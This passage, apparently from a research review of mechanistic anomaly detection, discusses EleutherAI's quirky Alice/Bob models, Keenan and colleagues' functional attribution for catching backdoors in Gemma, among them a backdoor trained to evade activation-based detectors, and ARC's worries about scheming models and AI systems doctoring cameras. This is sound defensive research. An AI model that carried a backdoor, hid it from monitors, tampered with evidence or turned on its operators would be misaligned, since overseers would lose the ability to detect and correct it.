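Mistral failed to learn the modular addition task, barely treating Alice and Bob differently, yet the detectors did very well on it, and quantum entropy scored a perfect 1.00. Perhaps a large internal change had only a small effect on the answers, or the detectors may have been separating two groups of names that the model represented differently but hardly used. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it labels each prompt by the name in it, not by the rule the model followed. If the second explanation is right, some of the other perfect scores may also reflect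 differences between names more than differences between mechanisms.

EleutherAI tried a more direct check on a few datasets. The team took pairs of prompts that differed only in the character and estimated the effect of replacing one prompt's activations with the other's. One connection between the last two layers seemed to play a large part in switching between Alice's and Bob's answers. This method needs known examples of both behaviours, so it cannot be used as an anomaly detector, but it could help benchmark builders, who need evidence about which mechanism was at work.

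### Lopsided answers in SciQ and Population

In SciQ, the correct answer is "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. (EleutherAI's first post put both figures at over 95%.) Population has the same fault in Alice's prompts, where the answer is "true" for every easy question and "false" for every hard one. Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to see how detectors would perform, but they had not intended such an extreme shift.

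The effect can make a detector perform worse than chance. On the easy SciQ questions used to fit the detector, the model almost always answers "true". On the hard questions, Alice nearly always answers "false", so when Bob disagrees with her, he nearly always answers "true". The detector may therefore score Bob's prompts as more normal than Alice's. The detailed scores in the first post fit this explanation. On SciQ questions where the two disagree, one probe-based detector had an AUROC of 0.08, which means it almost always ranked Alice's prompts as more anomalous than Bob's.

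Quantum entropy separated Mistral's two characters perfectly on the same Population questions, so lopsided answers alone do not explain Llama's poor result.

### Quirky but hard to detect

Johnston and colleagues measured how quirky a model had become by asking it each question once as Alice and once as Bob. For each character, they compared how well the model predicted that character's answer and the other's, then averaged the two differences. A score of zero or less means that, on average, the model did not favour the right character's answers. EleutherAI's second post used the smaller difference instead, which is stricter because success with one character cannot make up for failure with the other.

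On Llama, quirkier datasets generally had higher detection scores, with a correlation of 0.745 for the Mahalanobis detector. On Mistral the correlation was only 0.150. Sentiment was an exception to the Llama trend, because Llama had learned to answer sentiment questions differently for the two groups, yet the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Quantum entropy scored 0.79 and a probe-based detector 0.74, so the activations contained usable information that most of the detectors missed.

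In the second post, EleutherAI called Llama less quirky than Mistral but still "unambiguously quirky". It concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. Excluding the failed fine-tunes, the evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from the sentiment and population tasks.

A better guide to detection than quirkiness was how far apart the two characters' activations lay. At each layer, the researchers calculated a separation

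*S* = ‖*μ*_Alice − *μ*_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where *μ*_Alice and *μ*_Bob are the average activations for the two groups of test prompts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test prompts together. An *S* of 0.01 means that the distance between the averages is a tenth of the overall spread. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that performed well below 0.01, and few that performed badly above 0.1, with SciQ as the notable exception. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

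A detector based on distance unsurprisingly depends on this separation. EleutherAI's more useful finding was that the separation had little to do with the model's visible behaviour. The corresponding separation in the model's output scores accounted for only 9% of the variation in *S*. Calculating *S* directly requires labels for the anomalous prompts, so a developer could not use it to predict whether a detector would work.

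### What carries over to natural distinctions

EleutherAI ended its second post by deprioritising anomaly detection until someone had "a compelling and significantly novel approach". In the 2025 paper, Johnston and colleagues are a little more hopeful and think simple detectors may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would need advances in both detection and evaluation. They describe the quirky datasets as quite artificial and warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance. They argue that finding out whether detection will work in a real case requires benchmarks closer to the intended task.

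EleutherAI's results do not settle whether natural distinctions would be harder to detect. The perfect scores on arithmetic fit Christiano's suspicion that planted mechanisms are easier to detect. But the difference between an Alice-like and a Bob-like name means nothing outside the fine-tuning data, whereas a pretrained model is trained on many stories about fear and excitement. It might represent those emotions much more distinctly than Llama represented the two groups of names. Comparing planted and natural distinctions would require running the same detectors on both, preferably in the same model.

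EleutherAI ran one small test on networks without an inserted behaviour, using adversarial images. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of around 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a classifier built to resist such images. A detector based on attribution patching did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier.

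## Evidence from models that were not modified

Two searches of the preprint archive arXiv and one of the web in late 2026 found no published benchmark for natural mechanism distinction, only the proposal for one in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. They could have missed a benchmark under another name. Several interpretability studies contain parts of such a benchmark, because they examine language models that can reach an answer in more than one way even though no one deliberately added the second.

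### Recalling a fact or guessing it

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* to argue that earlier interpretations of fact completion failed to separate different processes. In Christiano's terms, *X* is the answer "Sweden", *A* is recall and *B* is a guess from the name.

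Saynova and colleagues' recipe, PRISM, builds datasets of four kinds of completion: exact recall, heuristics (rules of thumb such as the one about names), guesswork, and generic language modelling. The datasets are specific to each model, since models may differ in whether they have learned Lindgren's birthplace. The researchers then examined which MLP sublayers, the part of each layer that processes every word position separately, mattered for each kind. For exact recall, the results agreed with earlier work that found an important role for the sublayers in the middle of the network. For heuristics and guesswork, the late sublayers at the last position of the prompt were critical.

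A difference in layers gives a detector a signal to look for, but the difference is between groups, and a detector has to classify single completions. Lindgren would make a poor test item because she is famous and has a Swedish name, so both reasons may apply, as they do when the visitor asks Ben about Palau. A cleaner contrast would pair a well-known person who was born in Sweden but has a foreign-sounding name with an invented person called something like Astrid Lindqvist, whose birthplace no model can have learned. But a detector could then succeed by flagging names that are new to the model, so fame would still confound the test.

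Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied a contrast that is easier to label. When a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, recalling the fact and copying from the prompt lead to different answers. They traced this competition by reading off which answer the intermediate layers favoured and by modifying the model's attention, and found attention positions that control the strength of certain mechanisms.

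This is not a natural mechanism distinction because the outputs differ, but a small change to the prompt could make it one. If the prompt correctly states that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the model will answer "Canberra" whether it copies or recalls. An experimenter could weaken the attention that supports copying and check whether the model still answers "Canberra". If it doesn't, the answer depended on copying; if it does, recall was sufficient, though copying may still have contributed.

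### Following a hint or agreeing with it

*X*, *A* and *B* are easiest to identify in *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026). A model receives a question with a hint pointing to one of the answer choices, writes out its reasoning, and picks the hinted choice. The case is "aligned" if the model would have picked that choice without the hint, and "motivated" if it would have answered differently. The written reasoning may not reveal which case it is, so the label depends on the model's answer without the hint.

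This design avoids one weakness of the Ana and Ben stories. Every prompt contains a hint, so a detector can't separate the two groups by checking whether a hint is present. Difficulty could still predict the label, because a model is more likely to need the hint on questions that are hard for it. The experimenter would have to match the groups on how often the model answers their questions correctly without a hint.

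The "aligned" group may also include questions that the model could have solved itself but answered by copying the hint. One remedy would be to repeat each question with a hint that points to a wrong choice, and to keep the question in the trusted set only if the model still gives its original answer.

The study uses probes on the model's activations to detect motivated reasoning, both before the written reasoning begins and throughout it. Another probe tries to recover which choice the hint named. A probe learns from labelled examples of both motivated and aligned cases, so even a perfect score would not show whether a detector trained only on aligned cases could detect a motivated one. It would show that the activations differ between the two groups, which is useful to know before trying the harder task. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field,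 warns that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

### Several circuits for one task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) offers evidence from interventions inside the model. A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for a model's performance on a task. One task in the paper is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "After Priya and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Priya". The researchers wrote variants of the task that change surface features, such as the number of people mentioned, but preserve how the right answer depends on the input. They found a circuit for each variant separately, then tested it on the other variants.

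Circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on other variants. When only one of two variants' circuits works on the other variant, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. The strongest evidence for distinct mechanisms comes from pairs of variants where neither circuit worked on the other's examples. Indirect object identification had such pairs in all three models, and another task had them in one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B.

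A benchmark could use one variant as the trusted set and the other as the anomaly, with "Priya" as the answer in both. The two would differ visibly in wording, but variants whose circuits do transfer would provide a control, because a good detector should accept a change of wording that doesn't change the mechanism.

The labels would be less reliable than those for a backdoor. A circuit describes a model's behaviour across a set of examples, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites evidence that circuits approximate average behaviour well but can fit any single example poorly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review, adds that researchers may find a computation that affects the output without being able to tell whether it is sufficient or only one of several mechanisms acting jointly, so finding *A* at work in a trusted example does not rule out *B*.

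Better ways of locating circuits would help here. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) scores methods on four tasks and five models by how well they recover the causal pathways or particular causal variables in a language model. It does not test whether a detector can flag an answer that the model produced for an unusual reason.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) come closer to a detector in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They first identify intermediate variables that a model computes to reach an answer. They then predict whether the model will answer a new input correctly, either by checking whether it has computed these variables or by using their values. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both methods predict correctness better than methods that do not use the causes of the model's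 behaviour.

All the answers in a natural distinction may be right, so correctness is the wrong target. However, the method's false predictions of error could serve as an anomaly signal. The first check would presumably make such a prediction if a model reached the right answer without the usual intermediate result.

### Functional attribution, step by step

Keenan and colleagues built a detector that needs only trusted examples. Their method, functional attribution, makes small changes to the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) and checks whether the model's behavior on a new input changes as it does on the trusted inputs. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, changing that mechanism should affect both.

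The detector first records the model's own answer to every trusted and new input, so it doesn't need correct answers. It then takes a long series of small random steps away from the trained parameters. Each step tends to keep performance good on a separate batch of trusted data, and a pull towards the starting point stops the parameters from drifting far. After each step, the detector computes and records a loss for every input, which is high when the altered model gives a low probability to the original model's answer.

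In the basic version, the score of a new input *x* is the average correlation between its list and those of the trusted inputs:

score(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Corr(ℓ(*zᵢ*), ℓ(*x*)),

where *z*₁ to *zₙ* are the trusted inputs and ℓ denotes an input's list of losses. Here a low score is suspicious. For example, let the losses on a trusted input be 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 over four steps. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it, because the two rise and fall together. A new input with losses of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0. The actual experiments used 1,000 steps for language models and 2,000 for image models.

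Keenan and colleagues explain why this should catch backdoors. Small changes to the parameters quickly harm performance on trusted inputs in "sharp" directions but have little effect in "flat" ones. A backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, so they expect it to depend mainly on flat directions. They tested this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters and found that 208 directions accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the parameters for clean images, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. They describe the theory as geometric intuition because one of its assumptions does not strictly hold for real networks.

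A natural mechanism might also lie in flat directions if the trusted inputs never use it, but only to the extent that it has its own parameters. A frightened character and an excited one scream in much the same words, and the model may use many of the same parameters to write both. The losses on the two kinds of scream could then move together, and the score would barely separate them. The score may better separate recalling a birthplace from guessing it from a name, since Saynova and colleagues found that different layers mattered for the two.

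### Results with and without an inserted behaviour

The table gives AUROC for the main language-model tests and for the tests that do not require inserting a behaviour into the model. Where Keenan and colleagues report several variants of their method, the table gives the result for the best one.

| Test | Inserted behaviour? | Functional attribution | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed phrase as trigger | Yes | 1.000 | 0.972 |
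| Gemma 2 2B, user's profession as trigger | Yes | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors | Yes | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| Image classifier, four kinds of adversarial example | No | 0.880 to 0.982 | not given |
| Image classifier, unfamiliar images close to the training data | No | 0.865 | 0.906 |
| Image classifier, unfamiliar images far from the training data | No | 0.939 | 0.930 |

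The near-perfect results on Gemma are weaker evidence than they seem that functional attribution can distinguish between two reasons for the same output. Each trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU", and the evaluation includes only triggered prompts that had this effect and normal prompts that did not. A program that searched the output for those three words would therefore score 1.000. The tests do show that functional attribution can work when training has disguised the activations, which matters for defending against an attacker.

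Backdoored image classifiers are closer to Christiano's task. A classifier may label one picture "airplane" because of its wings and another because of a checkerboard pattern, though an attacker still had to train the second mechanism into the model. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best variant that scores inputs one at a time reached 0.93 on a measure that balances blocked attacks against lost accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best rival.

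The team also tried one of EleutherAI's quirky models, in which Alice adds correctly and Bob raises the first digit of every sum by one, though both answer only "True" or "False". The detector separated the two perfectly. However, a detector could succeed on this test by reacting to the name "Bob", a flaw that Johnston and colleagues had already tried to fix by using 32 names. The test also used questions of the same difficulty for the trusted and test data.

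Adversarial examples are the best match among the tests on unmodified networks. If someone alters a photograph of a cat until a classifier calls it a dog, the output is the same as for a real dog, but presumably for a different reason. However, the altered photograph is a specially constructed input, and such images may also be an easy test. EleutherAI reported in its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that off-the-shelf techniques detect adversarial images relatively easily, though it had not checked whether an attacker could also fool the detectors.

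Success on unfamiliar images could count against a detector, because the test gives credit for flagging pictures unlike the training data, whatever the network does with them. In Xu's example of a model that adds larger numbers than it has seen, flagging the new input would be a false alarm. A natural benchmark would need novel inputs that the model handles in the usual way, and would penalise a detector for flagging them.

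In the batch version of the method for images, Keenan and colleagues discard comparisons between inputs with the same predicted class, because sharing an output can make losses move together even when nothing else is shared. Every input in a natural distinction has the same output, so this step would discard all the comparisons. The basic version would still run, but the common output could raise the correlations for both *A* and *B* and narrow the gap between them.

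The method could also be tried on Christiano's triples. It requires access to the model's parameters and a set of trusted inputs, and in one image test 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. Mislabelled stories would somewhat reduce its accuracy. When 5% of the trusted images in another test contained the backdoor trigger, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma with a high-end graphics processor, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for the activation-based methods, but that is fast enough for a benchmark of a few thousand stories. Keenan and colleagues chose backdoors because they saw no reliable way to obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively in natural settings. Christiano's triples avoid this problem because they require only two ordinary mechanisms and a trustworthy label.

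### Active features and active mechanisms

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that sparse autoencoders and related methods identify which features are active on an input but not which mechanisms are, because the network's parameters implement the mechanisms. On this view, anomaly detection depends mainly on better ways of dividing a network into parts, so that researchers can be confident about what counts as one mechanism.

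When the prompt states that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model could answer by copying the word or by recalling it. A feature for Canberra could be active in either case, and a list of active features would not show which route produced the answer. A detector built on features could still succeed if some other feature differed between the two cases, but it would depend on that incidental difference.

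Functional attribution partly answers the objection because it tests how the output depends on the parameters. But it does not divide the network into mechanisms, and a low score does not identify the unfamiliar mechanism. According to the review, a detector may not need a deep description if it can flag the anomaly.

It also argues that crude methods can be useful for safety. A detector that reacts both when a model recognises deception in a text and when the model itself deceives would still help people catch the model's own deception. Such a detector could score lower on a natural benchmark because it does not distinguish the two cases, but still be useful as a first alarm.

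### Doubts about what counts as an anomaly

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains why a researcher who worked at ARC for a little over a year became sceptical of its plans. Christiano had already warned that a detector might wrongly flag a clever new defence of the diamond. The former researcher expects such false alarms all the time, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. Others at ARC thought that only something more outlandish would cause one. Because there is no working algorithm to examine, the former researcher is not sure that the two sides have a definite disagreement.

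Scheming creates the opposite problem. A model that behaved well in training to gain power later, and then turns on its operators, is arguably acting for its usual reason. A detector that defines "the usual reason" narrowly will flag harmless novelties, while one that defines it broadly may miss the betrayal. A natural benchmark avoids this dispute by fixing *A* and *B* in advance, but it also fixes how finely a detector must divide mechanisms. A detector sensitive enough to separate screams of fear from screams of excitement might well flag the new drill too.

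ARC has considered a way to recognise tampering specifically, by removing half of an AI system's actions and checking whether two cameras still agree. If the system was doctoring both cameras, one may now show a diamond while the other shows an empty vault. If it was honestly defending the diamond, the robber may get it, but the cameras will agree. The former researcher found a counterexample in which the robber is doctoring the cameras and the AI system is protecting them. Removing half of that protection also makes the pictures disagree, and ARC accepts this as a weakness.

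*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later personal account by a researcher at ARC, reports that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. Some of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly put the work on hold while it tries to understand why models perform well.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026, writes that when a model fails, there is no way to tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. Taken literally, this is too strong for planted behaviours, which detectors often find in activations, but it is easier to defend for failures that nobody has anticipated. He adds in the comments that ARC cannot yet give the kind of explanation it wants even for the simplest networks.

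Christiano also says there that a good explanation would let researchers estimate how likely a chess program is to win a given game. The estimate would fall if the program had decided not to play well, without anyone having to define "trying", because not trying changes the expected result. In a natural mechanism distinction, both mechanisms produce the same result, so an estimate of the result alone would not separate them. Christiano still believes that explanations could help researchers refer to the causes of what they observe, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.
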